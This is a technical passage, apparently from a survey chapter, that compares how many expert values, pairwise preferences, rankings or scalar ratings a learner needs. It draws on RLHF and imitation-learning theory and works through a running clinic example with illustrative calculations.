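When the clinic measures a value by letting the expert finish one episode, chance affects the result. Suppose each visit brings 0 or 1 points with equal probability. The total over 20 visits then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. To detect a one-point difference between two treatments at two standard errors, the clinic needs about 40 episodes for each treatment. If the expert could state exact values, one report for each treatment would be enough.

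The noise also removes most of the reduction in episodes from the previous calculation. Exact values for the same patient might differ by at most 1 point, but recorded totals can differ by up to 20 points by chance. The same proof then gives 37 million episodes again, and about ten times as many if each episode tests only one of the ten treatments. The bound quoted earlier for pure trial and error was 8 million episodes.

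Ross and Bagnell's bound for random treatments and a fitted prediction function includes an error term of order H√|A|(log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4) after n recorded episodes. Halving this error takes 16 times as many episodes. They attribute part of this slow rate to the prediction step and note that other training methods avoid it.

For a finite set of states, Sun and colleagues prove a better rate when the expert gives noisy but unbiased values for every treatment at each visited state. In the one-decision clinic, the average loss over N visits is of order √(|S| ln|A|/N), and they prove a matching lower bound. With the constant set to one, the learner needs about 92,000 visits, compared with 412,000 when it sees only the noisy reward of the treatment it gives. The number of visits falls by a factor of about 4.5, but each visit requires ten values from the expert.

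### Expert values against rewards alone

Sun and colleagues also construct a problem in which expert values save far more. In the clinic's terms, the learner chooses between two drugs at each of 20 visits, and the patient's benefit, between 0 and 1, appears only at the end. There are about a million possible sequences of drugs. A learner without an expert has to try them one by one, and its total loss over N training episodes is at least of order √(SN), where S is the number of states, also about a million. If the constant is one, the learner needs about 420 million episodes to bring its average loss down to 0.05.

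With exact values, the first episode shows which drug is better at the first visit, which rules out half of the sequences. The next episode does the same for the second visit, and AggreVaTe finds the best sequence after about 20 episodes. With noisy values, it rules out sequences more slowly, but the total loss still grows only with powers of ln S. AggreVaTe would then need about 1.1 million episodes by the same illustrative calculation.

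This is evidence that an expert helps, but not that values help more than actions. The problem has a fixed starting point, no randomness before the final reward and an optimal expert, so a single demonstration would also reveal the best sequence of actions.

### A few questions and a great deal of exploration

*A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an expert may have to answer only a few questions if the value of a state under her policy is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. The learner sees rewards and can return to the state it has just left, as in a simulator. When asked, the expert names only the action she would take.

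The DELPHI algorithm tests guesses of the weights for contradictions. A treatment is consistent with a guess if the predicted value of the current state equals the expected immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state. With the true weights, the expert's treatment is always consistent. DELPHI takes the most optimistic weights not yet ruled out and applies consistent treatments to simulated patients. If it reaches a state where no treatment is consistent, the guess must be wrong, and it queries the expert for her choice of treatment. Her answer gives a new linear equation for the weights.

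Each equation is independent of the earlier ones, so with exact expectations there can be at most d + 1 questions. If DELPHI stops finding contradictions, its predictions are correct for the policy it is following. Because it chose the most optimistic guess, that policy is at least as good as the expert's.

When expectations are estimated, DELPHI needs on the order of d log(B/ε) questions and, up to logarithmic factors, d²H⁵|A|B⁴/ε⁴ simulated decisions, where B limits the size of the weights. With ten features, B = 20 and all constants equal to one, the long clinic's expert would answer about 30 questions and the learner would make about 500 trillion simulated decisions. Without an expert, the number of decisions grows exponentially in the worst case. Amortila and colleagues prove that any learner that explores a polynomial amount needs at least about √d questions. This is fewer than DELPHI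 needs, so it may be possible to ask the expert less.

### When expert values reveal nothing

Li proves a lower bound for learners with a more informative expert but no assumption about features. The learner can choose any state and action, even a state it has never reached, and an oracle returns the exact Q-value under the expert's policy. The expert is optimal, but her policy is not in Π.

For any C up to 2^H, where H is the number of decisions, there is a class of C policies for which every learner needs on the order of C queries, to a simulator or to the oracle, to come within 1/4 of the best total reward of 1. Li states this theorem informally and sketches the proof. With 20 decisions, C can be about a million. If the class contained the expert's policy, the number of queries would grow only with log C, which is about 14 when C is a million.

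In the clinic example, the learner chooses between two treatments at each visit, and one hidden sequence of 18 treatments leads to a condition that can be cured by the right choice at the next visit. Every other sequence gives the patient one of about a million rare diseases, each with its own cure. The expert knows all the cures, so every treatment at the first 18 decisions has a value of 1. The learner can't memorise a million cures, so it has to find the hidden sequence. The expert's values contain no information about which sequence it is because, as with the intensive regimen, they describe what she could achieve after taking over.

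Li extends the bound to experts who report actions, because a learner can find an optimal action by asking for the value of each one. The extension requires that the expert's choice among equally good treatments give no hint of the hidden sequence. If she followed that sequence when treatments were equally good, one demonstration would reveal it, although her values would not.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the lower bound as a limit on computation and notes that statistically efficient imitation remains possible. But Li's theorem bounds the number of queries, so unlimited computing power would not remove the limit. The ρ-estimator of Rohatgi and colleagues is efficient in a different sense, because its guarantee depends on how closely some policy in Π matches the expert's episodes. If the expert avoids the hidden sequence, even the closest policy in Π cures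 only about half of the patients she would cure, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

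## Preferences between pairs

A doctor may be unable to say whether a treatment is worth 18 points or 19.55, but still know which of two treatments is better. Developers of language models use such comparisons to train *reward models*, programs that predict how much people would like an answer. If the clinic's expert never erred, 900 comparisons would be enough to solve the one-decision problem. Real experts err, most often when two options are close in value, so the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how much the options differ.

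### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of these errors gives every option a reward r. The probability that the expert prefers option a to option b is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

An expert who followed this formula exactly would prefer each of two equally good treatments half the time, and would prefer the better treatment 73% of the time when the two differ by 1. Since 1 is the largest possible difference in the one-decision clinic, this expert would prefer the worst treatment to the best in 27% of cases. Multiplying the rewards by a constant greater than 1 before applying σ describes a more reliable expert.

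Solving the formula for the rewards gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln(P/(1 − P)).

The learner can therefore work out the size of the difference between two rewards from how often one treatment wins, unless the better one always wins. But it can't learn the level of the rewards, because adding the same number to the rewards of all ten treatments for a patient type doesn't change the probabilities. It also can't rank treatments against each other if no chain of comparisons connects them. If the expert compares treatments 1 to 5 only with one another, and 6 to 10 only with one another, the learner can't tell which group contains the best treatment.

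Nine pairs are enough to connect ten treatments, but the choice of pairs affects how precisely each difference is estimated. If the expert compares treatment 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on, the estimated difference between 1 and 10 is the sum of nine estimates. If these are independent and equally precise, the sum has nine times the variance of a single estimate.

The formula for the difference also assumes that the learner knows σ. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if σ is unknown, or if the better option always wins. Suppose a steady treatment gives every patient the same moderate benefit, while a risky one gives 70% of patients the full benefit of 1 and the rest nothing. An expert who compares individual outcomes without error always ranks full benefit above moderate and moderate above none. The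 steady treatment is better on average if a moderate benefit is worth 0.8, and worse if it is worth 0.6, but her answers are the same in both cases.

### The cost of a close call

Suppose treatment 4 is worth 0.05 more than treatment 7 for some type of patient. The expert prefers treatment 4 with probability σ(0.05), or about 0.5125. If the clinic asks for n comparisons and follows the majority, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, limits the probability of a wrong choice to

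exp(−2n × 0.0125²).

This bound falls to 5% at about 9,600 comparisons. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and a normal approximation gives about 4,300. Under both estimates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. A gap of 0.5 would take about 100 comparisons, and so would a gap of 0.05 if the expert were reliable enough to choose as if the rewards were ten times larger.

The calculation also requires independent answers. A doctor asked the same question 9,600 times will repeat her answer, so the clinic would need many doctors or many different patients of the same type. But the clinic can leave some close comparisons unsettled. Choosing treatment 7 here loses 0.05, exactly the average loss the clinic tolerates.

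### Estimating many rewards together

Comparisons of different treatments can share information if their rewards depend on common features, such as the drug's class and the patient's age. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner chooses the weights θ̂ under which the expert's answers are most probable. If the comparisons cover all the features, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance from the true weights θ* satisfies

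‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences over the n pairs that the expert compared. The bound therefore applies only to those pairs, or to others like them.

On the right side, C is a constant, and d is the number of weights to learn. The remaining factor, γ, is the smallest slope of σ over all the reward differences the model allows. If the largest difference is D, then

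γ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^−D).

The published lemma uses the largest reward instead of D, the largest difference in reward, but its proof uses D. When two options are nearly tied, raising the difference by 0.1 raises the better option's probability of winning by 2.5 percentage points. At a difference of 10, the better option wins 99.995% of the time, and raising the difference to 11 adds less than 0.003 percentage points. When the difference is large, it is therefore easy to tell which option is better but hard to estimate by how much. The factor 1/γ² grows from about 26 when D is 1 to about 2 × 10^17 when D is 20.

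In the one-decision clinic, the bound reaches 0.05 at about 10 million comparisons if each of the 1,000 combinations of patient type and treatment has its own weight, and at about 134,000 if ten features determine the benefit. Both figures use C = 1 for illustration.

### When the best fit picks a bad treatment

Accurate estimates on the compared pairs don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here with two drugs. Drug A lowers the patient's benefit by 1 and drug B raises it by 0.1. The clinic can give A, B, both or neither, so B alone is best. The expert compares "both" with "A alone" in all but one of the n comparisons, and "A alone" with "neither" in the last.

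With probability 27%, she wrongly prefers A in this one comparison. The most probable weights then make drug A beneficial, and the learner chooses a treatment that contains it, at a loss of at least 1. More data of the same kind concern only drug B, so the average loss stays above 0.1 for every n. The estimation bound still holds, because a large error on one pair out of n barely changes the average error.

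A *pessimistic* learner avoids this mistake. For each policy, it calculates the lowest value that any set of weights within the error bound would give, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. A single comparison cannot rule out that drug A is very harmful, so every treatment containing A gets a low score. The effect of B is well measured, so the learner chooses B alone. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic learner's loss shrank towards zero, while the ordinary learner's did not.

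In general, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most of the order of the estimation error multiplied by a *coverage* factor,

‖Σ^(−1/2) E[φ(s, π*(s)) − v]‖.

Here φ lists the features of the best policy's treatments, v is a fixed reference point, and Σ summarises how the features differ within the compared pairs. The reference point is needed because comparisons reveal only differences, and Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common features in the data. The coverage factor is small if the expert's comparisons varied the features that distinguish the best treatments from the reference, even if the data cover bad treatments less well. If Λ is the largest coverage factor allowed, no method can guarantee a loss below order Λ√(d/n), so the pessimistic method has the best possible dependence on Λ, d and n.

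The calculation isn't directly practical when the reward model is a neural network. Developers often penalise a policy for moving far from the model they started with, and Zhu and colleagues think their analysis gives a theoretical reason to do so. Their bound for nonlinear rewards is weaker, because it contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

Coverage also appears to matter in real preference data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to general instructions. They measured *connectivity*, which is low if two reward functions can agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test answers. They also measured the *margin*, the typical difference between the learned rewards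 of two answers.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10^−4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gave better results than the two datasets with low connectivity, both of which focus on safety. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

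### Rankings

The expert can also rank several treatments at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating them as repeated choices. The expert picks the best of K options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, she picks option a with probability

e^r(a) / Σ e^r(b),

where the sum runs over the options still available.

A ranking of ten treatments contains 45 pairs, but they aren't 45 independent reports. If treatment 4 beats 7 and 7 beats 2, the ranking can't place 2 above 4. We can measure the real gain by the Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large sample fixes the rewards. For K treatments of nearly equal value, one ranking is worth

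2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K)

separate comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. This is about 3.8 for four treatments and 14 for ten. The gain in time may be much smaller. In the word task from the first section, ranking four words took about 17 seconds and choosing between two would take about 5, so a ranking took as long as 3.3 comparisons.

A learner can estimate rewards from rankings by using the probability of the whole ranking, or by splitting the ranking into pairs and treating them as independent, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true weights, and that the whole-ranking method is more precise in large samples. In simulations with three features, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than of four. Their bound for finite samples favours splitting, but they think this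 is because their analysis of the whole-ranking method is too loose.

The model also treats comparisons between pairs that share no option as independent within a ranking, so a ranking of ten options contains five independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues point out an implausible consequence, that a learner could list five copies of option a and five of option b and collect five independent comparisons of a and b. They doubt that a person would rank copies this way, and suggest that the saving could be an artifact of the model.

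### Comparing whole episodes

In the long clinic, the learner has to find out where treatments lead as well as how good they are. The reduction of Wang and colleagues allows an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm, which expects numerical rewards, to learn from comparisons. It places an interface between the algorithm and the expert:

1. Record one reference episode, and start with every candidate reward function in a known class.
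2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new episode, check how much better or worse than the reference it is under each remaining candidate.
3. If the candidates nearly agree, return the difference without asking the expert.
4. Otherwise, collect many comparisons of the new episode with the reference, convert the share of wins into a reward difference, and remove the candidates that fit the collected differences poorly.

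The same procedure works for single decisions instead of whole episodes. If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons depends on the reward class and the required precision, but not on how many episodes the algorithm uses.

For finite sets of states and actions, with comparisons of immediate rewards, the learner needs on the order of H³|S||A|/ε² episodes and H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here α, called γ above, is the smallest slope of σ. With constants set to one, the long clinic needs 8 million episodes, as it did with rewards, and about 10 billion comparisons. If ten features determine the reward, it needs only about 1 million comparisons. Preferences therefore needn't make exploration harder, but they can require an enormous amount of expert time unless the reward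 is simple.

With this interface, the expert still has to give feedback at intervals during training. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) proposes REGIME, a method that collects all the comparisons in one batch. The learner first explores without any feedback and builds a model of how treatments change a patient's condition. It then uses this model to choose pairs of policies whose episodes should differ in the features that earlier pairs have covered least. The experts compare the resulting episodes, in parallel if necessary. Finally, the learner estimates the reward and computes a good policy from it.

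If we leave out the horizon and the size of the features and weights, REGIME needs on the order of

κ²d²/ε²

comparisons, where κ is one over the smallest slope of σ. The number of conditions and treatments doesn't appear, because the learner finds out where treatments lead without the expert's help. A clinic with a million conditions needs no more comparisons than one with 100 if the same ten features determine the reward. It does need more episodes. And if every combination of condition and treatment has its own reward, d equals |S||A| and the advantage disappears. Because the exploration doesn't use the reward, the same episodes can also serve to learn several different rewards, such as survival and quality of life.

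The factor κ is a serious problem when the expert compares whole episodes, because totals in the long clinic can differ by 20 points, which makes κ² about 2 × 10^17. Zhan and colleagues therefore also study an expert who compares two treatments in the same condition, judging each by the total reward it would yield if the best policy made all later decisions. Then κ depends only on how much reward one wrong treatment can lose. If that loss is at most 1 point, κ² is about 26. Recoverability, which reduced the number of action labels in DAgger, also reduces the number of comparisons here. But the expert has to imagine the best possible follow-up treatment instead of judging two completed episodes.

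Luck can also make comparisons between single episodes misleading. Suppose one drug gives 10 points to a tenth of patients and 0.9 to the rest, while another always gives 1 point. The first drug averages 1.81 points but loses nine out of ten comparisons between individual patients. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use a similar example to argue for comparing batches of episodes. With seven patients in each batch, the first drug has the higher average 52% of the time, and larger batches favor it more often.

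Their algorithm finds the best treatment for each state from comparisons of batches, without estimating a reward. It starts at the last decision and works backwards. The guarantee assumes that the expert always recognises which batch has the higher average. Unlike REGIME's count, the bound grows with the number of states, because the algorithm must find the best treatment in each one. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, can likewise need a different number of comparisons than reward modelling, because it fits a policy instead of a reward.

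### What response times add

The exponential factor arises because a choice doesn't show how easily the expert made it. Her response time can. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence at an average rate proportional to the reward difference, and decides when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. The resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If a tie takes one unit of time on average, a difference of x takes

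(2/x)·tanh(x/2).

Differences of 10 and 20 produce practically the same choices, but the decision takes 0.2 units in one case and 0.1 in the other.

The next table shows how many comparisons of one pair the learner needs to measure the difference x with a standard error of 0.1. The figures come from the Fisher information per comparison, which is 1/(2 + e^x + e^−x) for choices alone and tanh(x/2)/(2x) for choices with response times. They apply to a learner that knows the threshold.

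| Reward difference | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 509 | 433 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 49 billion | 4,000 |

With response times, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the difference between the two options instead of exponentially. Response times add almost no information near a tie, so they wouldn't reduce the 9,600 comparisons in the near-tie example.

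The model also describes only the time spent deciding. People comparing two long answers from a language model spend most of their time reading, and a doctor may pause because a nurse has interrupted her. A learner that treats these delays as hesitation would underestimate the difference between the options.

### Asking only when the answer matters

A learner that treats patients while it learns can need fewer comparisons if it asks only about cases it can't yet decide. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, by Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, studies a learner that keeps every preference function that is consistent with the expert's answers so far. When a patient arrives, the learner finds the best treatment under each remaining function. If the best treatment is the same under all of them, the learner gives it without asking. Otherwise it picks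 two of these best treatments at random and asks the expert to compare them.

For T patients, the number of questions is of order

min{T, d²/Δ²},

up to further factors. Here d is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how many times a new case can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For a weighted sum of features, it is close to the number of features. Δ is the smallest gap between the best treatment and any other, over all patients. With d = 10 and a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 40,000 questions, or 4% of the cases if the clinic treats a million patients.

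This figure is too low to be a guarantee, because the full theorem also multiplies d²/Δ² by the cube of the number of treatments and the cube of a term that grows with the complexity of the function class. With ten treatments, the first factor alone raises the figure to 40 million, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction in comparisons over a million patients. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the dependence on Δ is the best possible for a learner whose loss grows no faster than the optimal worst-case rate. Their lower bound is of order |A|/Δ², or 4,000 comparisons here, so better algorithms might need far fewer than the theorem's upper bound.

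The minimum gap is also a strict condition, because a single type of patient with two nearly equal treatments can make Δ tiny. Without this condition, the bound contains a term that grows with the square of the number of such patients, so the learner can ask many questions about cases where either answer would be acceptable.

For the long clinic, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of the algorithm at each of the 20 decisions. The expert compares two treatments by their long-run value, assuming she makes all later decisions. The learner can then outperform her, as AggreVaTe can, but without seeing any rewards. In the earlier example of the familiar drug, the learner will come to prescribe the better drug if the expert's comparisons favour it more often than not.

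The result assumes that the expert judges better than she acts. This is plausible if she prescribes out of habit or under time pressure, but not if she believes the familiar drug is better.

### When no set of rewards fits

The guarantees from the Bradley-Terry model depend on preferences that come from underlying rewards. Under the model, the odds that treatment 1 beats 3 must equal the odds that 1 beats 2 multiplied by the odds that 2 beats 3. For example, if 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3 with probability 70% each, both odds are 7 to 3, so 1 must beat 3 with probability of about 84%.

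Suppose the expert prefers 1 to 3 only 70% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the expert's, as measured by the KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities are 64%, 64% and 76%. The model orders the treatments correctly, but its probabilities are wrong and more comparisons won't correct them.

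Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data by comparing a set of Bradley-Terry preferences with a version distorted without changing the closest Bradley-Terry fit. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the predicted ones in both cases. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the distorted ones.

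The consequences are worse if preferences form a cycle. Suppose treatment 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 70%. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal, so the learner ranks no treatment above another. If the clinic mostly compares 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, treatment 1 appears best. If it mostly compares 2 with 3 and 3 with 1, treatment 2 does. The recommendation therefore depends on which pairs the clinic collected, even though the expert's preferences are the same.

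How the data were produced helps indicate whether the model is suitable. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly if, for a given question, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. The fitted reward for an answer is then the logarithm of its probability under the preferred source divided by its probability under the rejected source. The answers are not independent when developers edit a poor answer and record the edited version as preferred. The model may still fit such data, but this result no longer guarantees it.

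With cyclic preferences, there may be no best treatment. Wang and colleagues instead look for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle above, this policy chooses each of the three treatments a third of the time. To find such a policy, they have two copies of the learner treat separate patients, each trying to produce the result that the expert prefers. If her preference depends only on the patients' final conditions, both copies can use existing algorithms for rewards that change from one episode to the next. If the algorithm's total loss grows like the square root of the number of episodes, the learner comes within ε of a von Neumann winner after on the order of 1/ε² episodes.

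## Scalar ratings, and when they beat comparisons

A learner can solve the one-decision clinic's problem with 1,000 ratings only if the expert never errs. A real doctor may rate the same outcome 0.6 on Monday and 0.8 on Friday, so the learner has to average many ratings.

### Filling in the table

Let σ, which stood for the logistic function in the previous section, now be the standard deviation of the error in a single rating. The average of m ratings then has a standard error of σ/√m. If the clinic divides n ratings evenly among all combinations of patient type and treatment, each combination gets n/(|S||A|) of them, and reducing the standard error to ε takes

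n = σ²|S||A|/ε²

ratings. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, each combination needs 400 ratings, or 400,000 in total. This is close to the 412,000 in the first section, which also included a term for the failure probability. No method can do much better in the worst case. Nine treatments may be only slightly worse than the best one, the learner needs about 1/ε² ratings to rule out each of them, and ratings for one type of patient contain no information about another. If ten features determine the benefit, however, the number of features replaces |S||A|, and about 4,000 ratings are enough.

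A clinic may have to use existing ratings of the treatments its doctors chose. The learner then needs good data on the best treatments, but not on all the others. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, measure this coverage by

C* = max d*(s, a)/d(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the share of records in which a patient of type s received treatment a, and d*(s, a) is the same share under the best policy. If the doctors choose among ten treatments at random, C* is 10. If they already give the best treatment to half the patients of each type, C* is 2. For ratings that are correct on average, the bound of Ji and colleagues implies that on the order of σ²|S|C*/ε² ratings are enough. With constants set to one and logarithms left out, the clinic needs 400,000 ratings from doctors who choose at random, but only 80,000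 from the better doctors.

The learner must also avoid being misled by treatments with few ratings. Like the pessimistic learner in the previous section, it subtracts a penalty from each treatment's average rating and picks the treatment with the highest score. For the clinic, the penalty is about 3/√m if its constant is one. A treatment with a single lucky rating of 1.5 then scores below zero, while one that averages 0.8 over 200 ratings scores about 0.6.

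### One rating per decision or one per episode

In the long clinic, the expert can rate each of the 20 decisions or give one total at the end. Developers of language models have the same choice when a model solves a problem in many steps. They call step ratings *process supervision* and totals *outcome supervision*. Totals are easier to collect, but the learner has to work out which decisions raised or lowered them.

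Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a simple way to do this:

1. Split the recorded episodes into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the reward function, from a known class, whose sums over each episode come closest to the recorded totals.
3. Use this function to fill in a reward for every decision in the second half.
4. Apply any method that learns from recorded step rewards.

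The fitted function can contain errors that don't show up in the totals. It might overrate all first visits by 0.5 and underrate all second visits by 0.5, which does no harm because every policy still gets the right total. But other errors might cancel out in the recorded episodes and not in those of a new policy. Requiring records of every sequence of treatments that the new policy might use would guard against this, but if doctors choose the best treatment half the time at each visit, only about one patient in a million receives the best treatment at all 20 visits.

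Jia and colleagues prove that such records are unnecessary if the data cover each combination of condition and treatment, whatever came before. If earlier treatments don't affect the patient's condition, the coverage factor C in this example is 2 instead of a million.

This is because, when recorded patients are in the same condition at visit 10, what happens to them next doesn't depend on how they reached that condition. If the function's error over the first nine visits varied among these patients, later errors couldn't consistently cancel these differences, and the errors in the totals would vary too. Small errors in the totals therefore imply that the error up to any common condition is nearly the same for everyone who reaches it. A new policy that mostly keeps patients in common conditions can't turn these nearly constant errors into a large one.

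If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

H^1.5 · √(C log|R|/n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. They extend the result to comparisons of whole episodes, but with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible total.

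Even a polynomial factor matters when H is 20. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) determine the factor for totals between 0 and H. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² episodes, and they prove that some problems require at least order H⁴/ε², even with only two actions and no randomness in where they lead. This is a factor of H more than step ratings need. With C = 2, constants set to one and logarithms ignored, the long clinic would need 320,000 episodes with totals and 16,000 with step ratings. But each episode with step ratings requires 20 of them, so the expert gives 320,000 numbers in both cases.

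The comparison also depends on how accurately the expert judges a total. Suppose that doctors choose between two treatments at random at each visit, that these choices have no later effects, and that the learner wants to measure the effect of the choice at visit 7. Step ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. A total formed by adding up 20 such ratings has a standard deviation of 2.2, so the learner needs 20 times as many episodes as with step ratings, which again means the same number of ratings. But the assumptions of Ren and Xie also allow an expert who gives every patient either 0 or 20 points, with the right average. The standard deviation can then reach 10, and the learner needs 400 times as many episodes and 20 times as many ratings. Step ratings have less of an advantage when the learner must also find out how treatments affect patients' later states, because they don't help with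 that.

### When a total is not enough

These guarantees apply to totals that are sums. Suppose instead that a patient recovers only if all 20 treatments are right, and that doctors choose each one at random from two options. Each option appears often in the records, but only about one patient in a million recovers, so nearly every record shows the same failure. Ren and Xie prove that for such outcomes, the number of episodes a learner needs can grow like 2^H. If the expert marked each decision as right or wrong, a single patient would be enough, since a wrong mark would show that the other treatment was right. Ren and Xie also identify outcomes that combine the steps in a more complicated way than a sum but preserve enough information about each step to keep the number of episodes polynomial.

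Totals can also be insufficient when the learner gathers its own episodes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that, for totals between 0 and 1, needs on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a measure of the candidate functions' complexity. C_cov describes how well the best possible dataset could cover all policies at once. The algorithm fits the rewards and long-run values together and favours optimistic estimates to encourage exploration. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck in a part of the problem where new episodes never correct its mistaken rewards.

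Chen and colleagues also describe a problem with only two decisions in which each reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. Even if the learner knows where every action leads, the number of totals it needs grows exponentially with d. With step ratings, about d²/ε² episodes are enough, where ε is the tolerance. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.05, that is 40,000 episodes if the constant factor is one.

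Developers sometimes create step ratings from outcomes. They stop an episode after some action, let a policy μ finish it several times and average the results to estimate Q, the action's long-run value under μ. Using Q itself as the reward for the step can favour the wrong policy, because adding up Q across steps can count later benefits more than once. Suppose drug A brings 1 point at the first of two visits and nothing at the second, while drug B brings nothing at the first and 0.6 points at the second. Drug A is better, but its Q-values are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, while those for B are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2.

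Jia and colleagues prove that the *advantage* avoids this problem. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average value of the state under μ. By the performance difference lemma, the expected advantages over an episode add up to the difference in total reward between the new policy and μ. So the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest reward, whichever policy μ the developer used.

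### Ratings against comparisons on one decision

Suppose treatment 4 is worth g more than treatment 7 for one type of patient, and the expert gives n ratings, half for each treatment. If her errors are roughly normal, the standard tail bound limits the probability that treatment 7 ends up with the higher average to

exp(−ng²/(8σ²)).

With a gap of 0.05 and σ = 1, this bound falls to 5% at about 9,600 ratings, the same as the number of comparisons needed under the Bradley-Terry model in the previous section. The numbers match because, near a tie, the better treatment's chance of winning under that model exceeds one half by g/4. Putting g/4 into Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−ng²/8), which is the bound for ratings with σ = 1. For small gaps, the number of ratings needed is therefore σ² times the number of comparisons.

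Halving the noise in the ratings cuts the number needed to a quarter, or 2,400. If ratings must be between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so 2,400 are always enough as long as they are correct on average. But a learner needs only about 100 comparisons from the more reliable expert in the previous section.

A fairer test assumes that the same judgement produces both kinds of report. Suppose the expert forms an impression of each treatment that equals its true benefit plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. To rate a treatment, she reports her impression. To compare two, she forms an impression of each and names the treatment with the higher one. The same inequality then requires about 7,500 comparisons or 9,600 ratings, but the comparisons take about 15,000 impressions because each involves two treatments. Comparisons therefore take less of the expert's time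 if she spends most of it giving answers, while ratings take less if she spends most of it examining cases.

Ratings become more attractive as the number of treatments grows, because each rating of a treatment helps to compare it with all the others. For ten treatments of nearly equal value, estimating the differences equally well takes 1.8 times as many random comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model as ratings with σ = 1. For two treatments, it takes the same number of comparisons as ratings.

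### Ratings with a distorted scale

These calculations assume that ratings are correct on average. Some earlier models add a fixed, unknown bias to each treatment's ratings. If this bias favours the wrong treatment by more than the true gap, no number of ratings can reveal the best one. Ji and colleagues instead assume that people distort the scale but keep the treatments in the right order. They model a rating as h(r, ε), where r is the true reward and ε is a normally distributed error, and require the average rating, h̄(r), to increase with r.

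In their main example, the rating is

h(r, ε) = r² + r²ε|ε|,

so a treatment with true reward r gets an average rating of r². Ji and colleagues describe this as a rater with extreme opinions, who marks poor results down and good results up. In fact, squaring lowers every value between 0 and 1. A treatment worth 0.9 gets 0.81, and one worth 0.2 gets 0.04.

The distortion makes some gaps harder to detect and others easier. Treatments worth 0 and 0.05 differ by only 0.0025 in their average ratings. If the noise kept a standard deviation of 1, the clinic would need 3.8 million ratings to tell them apart. Treatments worth 0.90 and 0.95 differ by 0.0925 in their average ratings, and the clinic would need about 2,800.

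Ji and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the loss of the pessimistic method. Both have the form

h̄⁻¹(√(V/n)),

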